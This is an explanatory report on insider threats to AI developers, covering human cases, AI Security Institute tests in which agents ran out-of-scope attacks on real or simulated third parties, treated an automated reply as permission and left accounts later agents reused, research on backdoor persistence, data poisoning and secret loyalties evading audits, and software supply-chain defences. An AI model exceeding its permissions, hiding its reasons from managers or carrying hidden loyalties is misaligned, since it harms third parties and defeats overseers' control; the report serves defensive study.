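A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he ruled that prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The order concerned what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, and he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai only months later, in late 2023. A background check in 2019 could not have found either the application or the start-up.

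Banerjee and Aarne list prosecution as what restrains insiders. Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September 2026 Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day. That exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. The sentence came over four years after the first upload, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. This might not do much to deter someone considering a similar theft.

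### The intern at ByteDance

The evidence for sabotage at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is much weaker, because nearly all of it comes from the company itself. In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had wrecked the training of ByteDance's AI models. ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training jobs of a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. It also said the rumours were seriously exaggerated in claiming that more than 8,000 chips were affected and that losses reached tens of millions of dollars.

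In November ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to an internal notice reported by Chinese media, the interference took place in June and July, and the intern did it because he was angry about how his team allocated computing resources. ByteDance said he had denied responsibility and blamed other interns. The company had reason to play down the damage in October, but by November it was seeking compensation and had reason to stress it.

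If the accusation is true, an intern was able to alter code that his colleagues' training jobs depended on. This is plausible because researchers may change experimental code many times a day, and reviewing every change as carefully as a product release would slow them down a lot. Failed training runs are also common, so the team would probably have suspected its own mistakes first. ByteDance has not explained how it found the cause.

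The alleged sabotage produced failures that people could notice. But an insider who wanted to make a safety classifier slightly worse at one kind of request would leave the training job running normally, and the company might not find the gap until somebody exploited it.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. He said xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

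On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. This person had got around the company's review process for such changes. xAI did not name them.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, provided the published version is the one that Grok actually uses. It would be a bad idea for secrecy-dependent safeguards such as monitoring rules. Stricter review also does nothing about bad changes that the company makes itself. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler,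 and xAI blamed an update of its own that had been live for 16 hours.

Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok answers in public and the answers were bizarre. They could read the February instruction because it was in plain English and Grok would display it. Neither bizarre public answers nor a readable instruction would help detect a change to model weights, or someone who only read the company's files.

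No outsider has verified either explanation, and a company under criticism may prefer blaming one employee to admitting that its managers approved something or that its controls were weak. The February employee, as Babuschkin describes them, sounds careless rather than malicious, and counts as an insider only in a loose sense.

| Case | Access the person had | Time before the company acted | How it came to light | Who says so |
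|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | An engineer's access to technical documents | About 19 months from the first upload | Google learned of his start-up and searched old logs | Jury verdict on trade secrets, now under appeal |
| Intern, ByteDance | Code used by colleagues' training jobs | One to three months, by ByteDance's dates | ByteDance has not explained; rumours made it public | ByteDance; the intern reportedly denied it |
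| Grok, February 2025 | The live system prompt | Not disclosed | Users read the prompt | xAI |
| Grok, May 2025 | The live system prompt | Hours | Users saw odd answers | xAI |

### Why there are probably more cases

Martin and Mercer say few cases of harmful AI insiders were known in 2025 because hardly anyone was looking, and because a case becomes public only if somebody discovers it, recognises it as an insider incident and publicises it. The same is true of human insiders. Ding's old uploads might have stayed undiscovered through December 2023 if Google had not heard about Beijing. ByteDance confirmed its case two months after the dismissal, under pressure from rumours.

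Secretly reading restricted material is the kind of insider misconduct least likely to lead to a trial. An engineer who opens a restricted ticket may be doing their job, so a log entry alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing. A company that becomes suspicious can dismiss the person privately, and may prefer to, since a trial would draw attention to the stolen secrets and the company's failure to protect them.

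Better reporting rules may not produce a public count either. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report their records of security violations and the number of people with each level of access, but these figures would go into the confidential annex for regulators. They also say their recommendations on insiders go further than what the industry does now.

The public cases are therefore probably an undercount, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Four incidents at three companies, found in four different ways, aren't enough to estimate how often insiders misuse their access.

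### Does an AI agent belong in the category?

Delaney and colleagues keep misbehaving AI models separate from human insiders, but assess both by means, motive and opportunity. For opportunity, they ask for almost identical evidence about what the person or model has permission to do and who is watching. Either could steal model weights, misuse a model's capabilities or sabotage research. A model that helps to write training data or evaluations could corrupt the next model, and the effects could build up over time.

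Human and AI insiders differ in motive. A company can check an employee's background and past security violations. It can test a model in situations where misbehaviour would seem advantageous, study the model's internal workings, or search the logs of its earlier work. The threat of prison would not deter a model, but the developer can retrain it. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model at once, so a flaw in its behaviour is like having the same untrustworthy employee in every team.

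One objection to calling an AI agent an insider is that an insider betrays trust, and a language model may not intend anything in the way a person does. Martin and Mercer take this objection seriously, even though they favour including AI in the definition. They discuss an experiment in which a model acted on an insider tip about a stock, against company policy, and hid the reason from its manager. In their view, this need not be deceit of the human kind, because the model's goal was to make money and management's disapproval had no bearing on that goal.

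The objection matters much more for assigning blame than for deciding who should be able to read the bug tracker, since a leaked fix does the same damage whether or not the agent meant to leak it. For a build pipeline, it makes sense to treat an agent with developer permissions as a possible insider and limit its access accordingly, while using different methods to judge whether it can be trusted.

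### What agents did in the AI Security Institute's tests

The best evidence that agents will go beyond their permissions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, carried out with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking, neither of which is normal for the public versions. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the human maintainer rejected it.

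AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, so the count is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it cannot say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

The instructions were partly at fault. OpenAI points out that the agents had a list of networks they could attack but no explicit rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed.

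The activity began on 25 July. AISI's job is to test dangerous behaviour, but nobody was watching the exercise live, and AISI noticed the activity only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

Mythos 5 was an outsider to the open-source project, much like Jia Tan before Collin trusted them. It was closer to an insider at AISI, which had given it a computer and an internet connection that it then used for something AISI had not allowed. But none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The incident is therefore evidence that an agent may exceed its permissions to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that it would act against the organisation it works for.

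In September AISI published results from its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. This time the whole internet was simulated, and the filters were again off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still did so occasionally.

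Astra may have behaved worse than it otherwise would because it noticed signs that the simulation wasn't real, or better because it suspected a test. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results, and says only that Astra could possibly attempt the same outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such attacks, but AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may be needed as well.

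Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company that lets software answer an agent's requests could have the same problem. The company's records would show a request and an answer, although no person had decided anything.

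### Agents inside the developer's own systems

OpenAI ran a test that was closer to a company coding agent's everyday work than AISI's exercises, which asked the models to hack something. It simulated Astra's behaviour on OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks (about one per 1,600), compared with 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol.

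So Astra did better than its predecessor on ordinary work and much worse in AISI's simulation. These results are compatible because most coding tasks can be finished within the rules, which gives an agent little reason to break them, while AISI's exercise was difficult. A low rate of flags on routine tasks may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent would do on the rare task where its permissions get in the way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Even at one flag in 1,600, a company that ran a million such tasks would have more than 600 flags to review.

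An agent can also leak fixes without exceeding its permissions. Martin and Mercer warn that outsiders could subvert an AI system with hidden instructions or poisoned data, and that a human insider could deliberately misuse one. Delaney and colleagues add that some staff can use versions of a model without the usual safety filters, which would make a malicious employee more dangerous. An agent that reviews every code change before release reads every fix before customers get it. Someone who could influence what the agent writes, or read its logs, might not need a source control account to learn about those fixes.

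Removing such access may be harder than dismissing an employee. In AISI's July exercise, one agent left behind public messages and accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. A developer that shuts down a misbehaving agent would also need to look for what it left behind, because the next agent may start with the same permissions and continue its work.

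## Can a backdoor in the model itself survive later safety training?

If an agent misbehaves because of a backdoor in its model's weights, taking away its permissions and deleting the accounts it left behind won't remove the backdoor. Every later agent that runs on those weights will have it too. Researchers have deliberately built models with backdoors, and in several experiments the backdoor survived later training, often in a much weaker form. Most of these experiments used small models and simple behaviours.

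### No line to delete

The unauthorised constant in Juniper's firewalls was one number in the source code, and Juniper could put the old one back. A backdoor in a model is harder to locate because training spreads what the model learns over millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, and a developer usually can't tell which of them produce a particular behaviour. Reinstalling the operating system or rebuilding the application around the model doesn't change these parameters. A new filter may block some of what the backdoor does, but it doesn't remove the backdoor.

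Crude tampering with finished weights is fairly easy to notice. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers save copies throughout training and record each one's performance, so random changes to the weights would show up as a sudden drop. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it in. Signing the approved weights can expose a swap, but if the model learned the backdoor during the company's own training run, the company will sign the backdoored weights.

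A backdoor of this kind changes how a model behaves but doesn't by itself send the developer's fixes to anyone. Weights are a file of numbers and can't open a bug tracker or a network connection. Someone who planted a backdoor in a chat model might get forbidden answers from it for years without learning anything about the company's next filter. To leak fixes, the model would have to run as an agent that can read them and send text out.

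### What later training does to a backdoor

In the best-known early result, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave, for example by writing code with security holes, only when a certain trigger appeared. They then gave the models safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The 2024 experiments also included adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that this could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

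Other researchers later repeated part of the experiment with two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model and the method used to insert it. Some of these choices had the opposite effect to the one reported in the 2024 paper. The original result is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but poor evidence of how often that would happen.

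Zhan and colleagues tested ordinary training rather than safety training. They took three coding models whose backdoors worked every time and trained them as an unsuspecting company might, first on examples of good work and then with rewards for solving programming tasks.

| Model size | Backdoor works at the start | After training on examples | After training with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
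| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so one percentage point represents a single trial. Training on the examples removed most of the backdoor, and training with rewards left the rest roughly unchanged. More training on the same examples weakened the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor further but didn't eliminate it. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the backdoor in advance to resist training, it still worked at the end of training in 76% of trials on that model and 36% on the largest.

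A backdoor that works once in twelve attempts could still be useful to an attacker who can try many times, but it would be a poor choice for someone who gets only one chance.

None of the three backdoors went off in trials without the trigger, so ordinary testing wouldn't have set them off. But the largest model had become much worse at its job. It solved 6.7% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 33.7% for the untampered version, and a company that ran this test would probably have rejected it. (The two smaller models had solved none of the problems to begin with, so there was no drop to notice.)

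### How much poisoned data it takes

An outsider who can't touch the weights may be able to get poisoned text into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models received more clean text, as is normal in development. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not.

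For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. If the number of documents needed stays constant as models grow, large models may be easier targets, because developers collect more text for them and an attacker has more places to insert poisoned documents. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

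The backdoor in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. Lamerton and Roger's work suggests that more complex behaviours take far more data to teach. They taught a model a fixed response to a fixed phrase with fewer than 1,000 examples, but needed about 60,000 conversations to teach it a more flexible hidden behaviour, which then appeared in about 70% of the cases where it should have.

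Souly and colleagues also continued training a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German when triggered, using only clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

One case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get around the model's safeguards in 2025. If that is right, the planted behaviour survived whatever training DeepSeek did afterwards. But people often get around models' safeguards without planted text, so a successful jailbreak alone wouldn't show that the text was responsible.

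Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who can only post text on the web, but weaker for an intruder who can read the company's filters and inspection results.

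### When the next model inherits the backdoor

Companies often make a new model by training an existing one further, so the new model starts with any backdoor the old one had. This can also happen between companies. Zhan and colleagues mention Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built on another developer's Kimi K2.5. There is no suggestion that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor, but if it had one, Composer 2 would have started with it.

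A company can instead train a new model from random starting weights, so that it doesn't inherit the old model's weights. But the backdoor may come back through the training data. If the poisoned documents are still there, the new model will learn from them as the old one did. Developers may also use an old model to write training examples for a new one, and those examples could carry the hidden behaviour.

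Checking the training examples may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment, *Phantom Transfer*, in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

The old model might also help run the new model's training. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) expects hidden loyalties to become dangerous once AI systems can train their successors on their own, because a compromised model could then pass on its loyalty without further help from the attacker. A fresh training run therefore reliably stops a backdoor from carrying over only if the company also removes the poisoned data, stops using examples the old model wrote, and keeps the old model out of the new one's training.

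### Can an audit find a secret loyalty?

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to covertly advance the interests of a particular person, company or government. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these evade some audits. It also mentions a commercial model, Grok 4, that looked up what Elon Musk had said before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, so it shows what a loyalty might look like but isn't evidence that anyone planted one.

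Lamerton and Roger built the simple versions by training three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model to encourage users towards extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined that way. At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user showed no such inclination, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

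They then tried to find the loyalty with black-box audits, which examine only what a model writes. Five techniques, including direct questions and prompts that begin the model's answer for it, found nothing, whether the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist or also knew what kind of conversation would activate this one. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and many still found nothing.

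An automated auditing agent did better when it knew both the name and the activating conditions, drawing out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its runs. Even this result was hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of runs before anyone had tampered with it.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary conversations and had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random examples from each mixture looked.

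| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appears in suitable conversations | Poisoned examples among those with the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Dilution had no clear effect on the loyalty, partly because the researchers added more clean data while keeping the amount of poison roughly constant. At the three dilution levels, a random sample of 100 training examples would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned examples. The monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned examples, which would be enough to start an investigation. However, a customer who receives only the finished model can't run this check.

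These experiments tested ways to find a loyalty and don't show whether one would survive later safety training. They also left out white-box methods, which examine a model's internals. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which a simple white-box test detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, though it may not work on models trained to evade it.

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, spent several years studying how to find backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger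 inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needs much more computing power, but was arguably the more successful approach as the models in the programme grew.

Neither approach solves the problem for large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search. A trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues also found that models develop "natural" trojans by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. A detector may therefore find a real weakness that nobody planted.

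They consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could reduce the danger, but a defender could not be certain that the model was clean afterwards. If a test no longer sets off the backdoor, the repair may have worked, or the test may no longer include the right trigger.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years. But he argues that they are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model develops harmful goals without anyone intending it. A secret loyalty needs an attacker, who must overcome practical problems.

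Timing is one difficulty for the attacker. Suppose a training run lasts a year and the attacker inserts a loyalty in month nine. The last three months of legitimate training might remove it, so the attacker also has to make it resist change. Waiting until the end would be easier, except that companies keep training their models after release. Zhan and colleagues' results partly support this argument. Ordinary training removed most of a backdoor that had not been prepared to resist it, but a prepared one survived much better.

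Banerjee's most testable claim is that there are few plausible principals. He counts perhaps 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if he includes every insider with access to training. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each. But in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the right name alone rarely exposed the loyalty, so auditors would also have to guess the activating conditions. Testing 25 names under 100 possible conditions, with 20 runs for each combination, would take 50,000 runs, and testing 2,000 names would take 4 million.

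Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. This seems useful while several companies have models of similar ability. But he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, which would leave no comparable model to check its work.

Another suggestion is to monitor what staff ask AI systems to do. Banerjee thinks an attacker would probably need an AI system's help to train a loyalty into a model, and would have to explain the task in fairly plain language. The company's chat logs might reveal the plan even if the AI system's work was too complicated to check. An attacker who prepared the poisoned model elsewhere and swapped it in would leave no such conversation in the company's logs.

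Defenders may also be able to copy the attacker's method, train their own loyal models and learn what traces the method leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because such traces may exist but defenders can't rely on finding them.

Finally, he argues that a company needs to catch each attacker only once. It can dismiss and report the employee responsible, then retrain the model with much more confidence. He concedes that this works less well against governments, whose hackers are hard to remove from a network completely. If they still have access when the company retrains, they can tamper with the replacement too.

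## What do signed updates and build records prove?

To make customers run an altered program or model, an intruder has to get it past the checks their machines perform before installing an update. Most of these checks use a signature or a record of how the developer made the release. They can show which key approved a file, whether the file has changed since, and sometimes whether it matches its source code. But they all rely on some part of the developer's pipeline that they don't verify, and an insider may control that part.

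### What a signature proves

A developer who signs code keeps a private key, and customers' machines hold the matching public key. To sign a release, the developer's software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. A machine with the public key can check the signature but can't make a new one, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single byte of the file. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody who could use the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the person had permission or knew what the file contained.

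In 2008, an attacker got into one of the signing systems at Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) reports that the attacker signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe, because it was in custom hardware that would release it only to someone physically present. But the attacker didn't need to take the key, since the system would sign whatever they gave it.

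Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. Hardware that prevents the key from being copied still helps, because an attacker can no longer use the key once the company removes their access. But Red Hat had no secure way to make customers' machines reject packages the attacker had already signed.

Fedora, a related Linux project, had a similar problem in August 2008, when an attacker got into the server where its staff typed the passphrase for the signing key. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. If the attacker had obtained the old key, they could have sent out their own "new" key the same way.

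Some systems also rely on certificate authorities, companies that vouch for who owns which key. A mistake by one of them can defeat the check even if the developer keeps its own key safe. Samuel and colleagues mention that VeriSign once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to someone who falsely claimed to work there.

### Requiring several keys

Samuel and colleagues designed TUF, the update framework, to keep customers safe even after someone steals a key. One of its methods is to require several signatures. Suppose a company has five keys, any three of which can approve a release, and each has an independent 5% chance of theft. There are ten ways to steal exactly three keys, five ways to steal exactly four and one way to steal all five, so the chance that a thief gets at least three is:

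10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single key. The company also has to consider losing keys, because it can't release anything if too few remain. The following table also assumes a 5% chance of losing each key.

| Rule | Thief can sign | Company can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five keys | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
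| Both of two keys | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any three of five keys | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Giving five people keys that each work alone is much riskier than having one key. Samuel and colleagues suggest that a small project could require both of two keys, which protects far better against theft but nearly doubles the risk of being locked out. The 5% probability is only illustrative, because they think the real one is hard to determine.

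Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all five keys are in the same build pipeline, someone who takes over the pipeline gets them all, and the company effectively has one key. Even a 1% chance of an intrusion that exposes all five keys at once raises the thief's overall chance from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

Separate keys also don't help if everyone signs the same altered file. The SolarWinds attackers changed the product during the build, so five honest employees with well-protected keys could all have approved the altered version.

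### Old updates and missing updates

An attacker can do harm without forging anything. TUF's *Security* describes a rollback attack, in which the attacker gives a customer's machine an older, validly signed release that still has a known weakness. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the files the machine already has, so the machine doesn't detect that an update exists. Someone who has read a draft fix could use a freeze attack to keep one customer exposed after everyone else has installed it.

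TUF counters rollback by having the machine reject any list of files older than the last one it accepted. It counters freezing by putting an expiry date on every signed list. An attacker who controls the download server can still block the update, but the machine will detect that its newest list has expired.

TUF also divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys. The targets role approves the actual files. The snapshot role (called "release" in the 2010 paper) records which lists belong together, and the timestamp role frequently confirms which snapshot is the latest. The root role decides which keys the others may use. Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each set of keys, provided the attacker could also answer customers' requests for updates:

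| Stolen keys | Install malicious files | Withhold updates | Mix files from different releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another list expires | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root list expires | Yes |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root list expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In practice, the separation may be weaker than the table suggests. Many projects would run the timestamp and snapshot roles automatically on a connected server, which would leave the targets keys as the only serious obstacle to a malicious update.

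The targets role can also delegate signing authority. In a trial with PyPI, the Python package registry, Samuel and colleagues let each developer sign only their own libraries. An AI company could give its classifier team a key that can sign classifiers but not model weights, so someone who stole it couldn't use it to replace the model.

Signed updates and build records protect a release only after someone has approved it. Samuel and colleagues explicitly assume that the developer manages its code securely, and an insider or an intruder with insider access breaks that assumption.

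### What a provenance record adds

Provenance records cover part of what happens before approval, because they describe how the developer built the file. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above Level 0. At Level 1, the developer supplies a record, which helps catch honest mistakes but is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs the record, so customers can detect changes made after the build. Level 2 also deters people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired for evading the controls.

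Level 3 is meant to stop tampering during the build, including by insiders and people with stolen credentials. The platform has to keep builds from affecting each other and keep the signing key away from the build steps that the project's developers write.

A provenance record is useful only if somebody compares it with what they expected. Suppose an attacker uses the developer's real build platform to build a release from an altered copy of the project, stored under a slightly different name. An accurate record would name that copy, so a customer's machine would reject the release if it checked for the official name, but would accept it if it checked only that the record had a valid signature.

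### Why TanStack's records were valid

That comparison would not have helped in the TanStack attack of May 2026. All 84 malicious packages had validly signed provenance records that named the correct repository, build platform and release workflow (the script that builds and publishes the packages). The records were accurate because the attackers had run their code inside the real pipeline. They had not modified the release workflow, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), so comparing it with the previous version would have found no difference.

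SLSA's own analysis found that npm's built-in records reach only its Level 2, although several reports described the packages as meeting Level 3. Level 3 forbids a build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or influencing later builds. The TanStack attackers did all three. SLSA concludes that the attack could not have worked this way on a platform that met Level 3.

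SLSA is right about its specification, but customers would have found it hard to act on the distinction. A customer could have demanded Level 3, but that rule would also have rejected TanStack's genuine releases if they came through the same Level 2 system. Level 3 also requires trusting somebody. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

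According to SLSA, its records can't show whether the code that ran was the code the developer intended to run. They also don't cover whether a workflow has more permissions than it needs. The attack on TanStack began with this kind of mistake, a workflow that ran code from an outsider's proposed change with the project's own privileges. Even on a Level 3 platform, attackers could still have used that mistake in other ways, such as stealing publishing credentials.

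SLSA's working draft on threats lists further gaps. SLSA has no control against two trusted people who agree to approve a bad change, a reviewer who approves without looking, or a harmful change that looks innocent. It also can't directly stop a producer who deliberately harms customers, which is close to what Jia Tan did as a maintainer of XZ Utils.

A much simpler check is an alert for packages published by a failed workflow run, which SLSA says could have revealed the TanStack attack within minutes. Both runs that published the TanStack packages had failed because the malware broke the project's tests. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outsiders, who InfoQ says noticed it in about 20 minutes. But better-written malware would have passed the tests and not triggered the alert.

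### Building the same thing twice

Someone who doesn't trust a build pipeline can repeat the build on another one and compare the result with the official release. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file, any difference needs an explanation. This check would have exposed the altered builds of SolarWinds' Orion software only if Orion's builds were reproducible and the second pipeline had not been compromised too.

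Ordinary builds of the same source code often differ for harmless reasons. The compiler, which translates source code into a program a computer can run, may record the time or use random numbers. Developers can usually remove these differences, but other obstacles are outside their control. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites the messaging app Telegram, which publishes instructions for reproducing its apps. Telegram found this especially hard on iPhones because Apple encrypts even free apps, so people can't easily read the official copy to compare it with their own build.

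Customers can also install the rebuilder's copy instead of the official one. In the TanStack case, the planted files were in the project's own cache, so they wouldn't have affected a rebuilder with separate machines. A rebuild can't help if the source code itself is bad, as Juniper's was.

For a company that keeps its code private, rebuilding carries a risk that open-source projects don't face. An outside rebuilder would need the source of every fix, preferably before customers get the update. This would give the company another check against tampering, but its unreleased fixes could then also leak from the rebuilder.

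### The compiler that copied its own backdoor

Rebuilding also relies on the build tools. If two rebuilders use the same corrupted compiler, they will get the same corrupted result. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in 1974, and Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it famous in a 1984 lecture (Wheeler, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, ACSAC 2005).

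Thompson's attack works because developers often compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. He made two alterations to a compiler. The first inserted a backdoor into the login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The second inserted both alterations into any new compiler it compiled. He could then delete both from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, and anyone who recompiled it with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler.

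Thompson tried this on another group's system. In 2021 he recalled that a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The victims noticed this and experimented until the self-copying stopped working, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found. Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) says the victims never noticed, even when they examined the compiled programs, because the compiler had also rigged the tool they used. Wheeler later corrected this account.

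Attackers have since used simpler versions of the idea. In 2015, developers who had downloaded a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, unknowingly put malicious code into their own iPhone apps. The security firm FireEye estimated that this affected more than 4,000 apps.

Wheeler's answer to Thompson is called diverse double-compiling, and he credits the original idea to Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, the tester has a suspect compiler, A, which an earlier copy of A produced from the source code s. The tester also needs a different compiler, T, that can compile s.

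1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B. It should behave as s describes, although its machine code will look different from A's because T produced it.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful build of s, A and B both behave as s describes, so they turn the same source into the same program and C will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, C will differ from A, because the backdoor isn't in s and there is no reason to expect T to add it.

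The test requires the compiler that produced A to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. T can have flaws, even backdoors, as long as they don't interfere with the test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the tester can choose T after the attack.

Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including one he had corrupted on purpose. He knows of only one public use by others, on a small compiler called GNU Mes. The testers used three Linux systems and got identical results each time. But all three used versions of the same compiler, GCC, as T, so Wheeler considers the added confidence limited. (They later used a different compiler too, though few details are available.)

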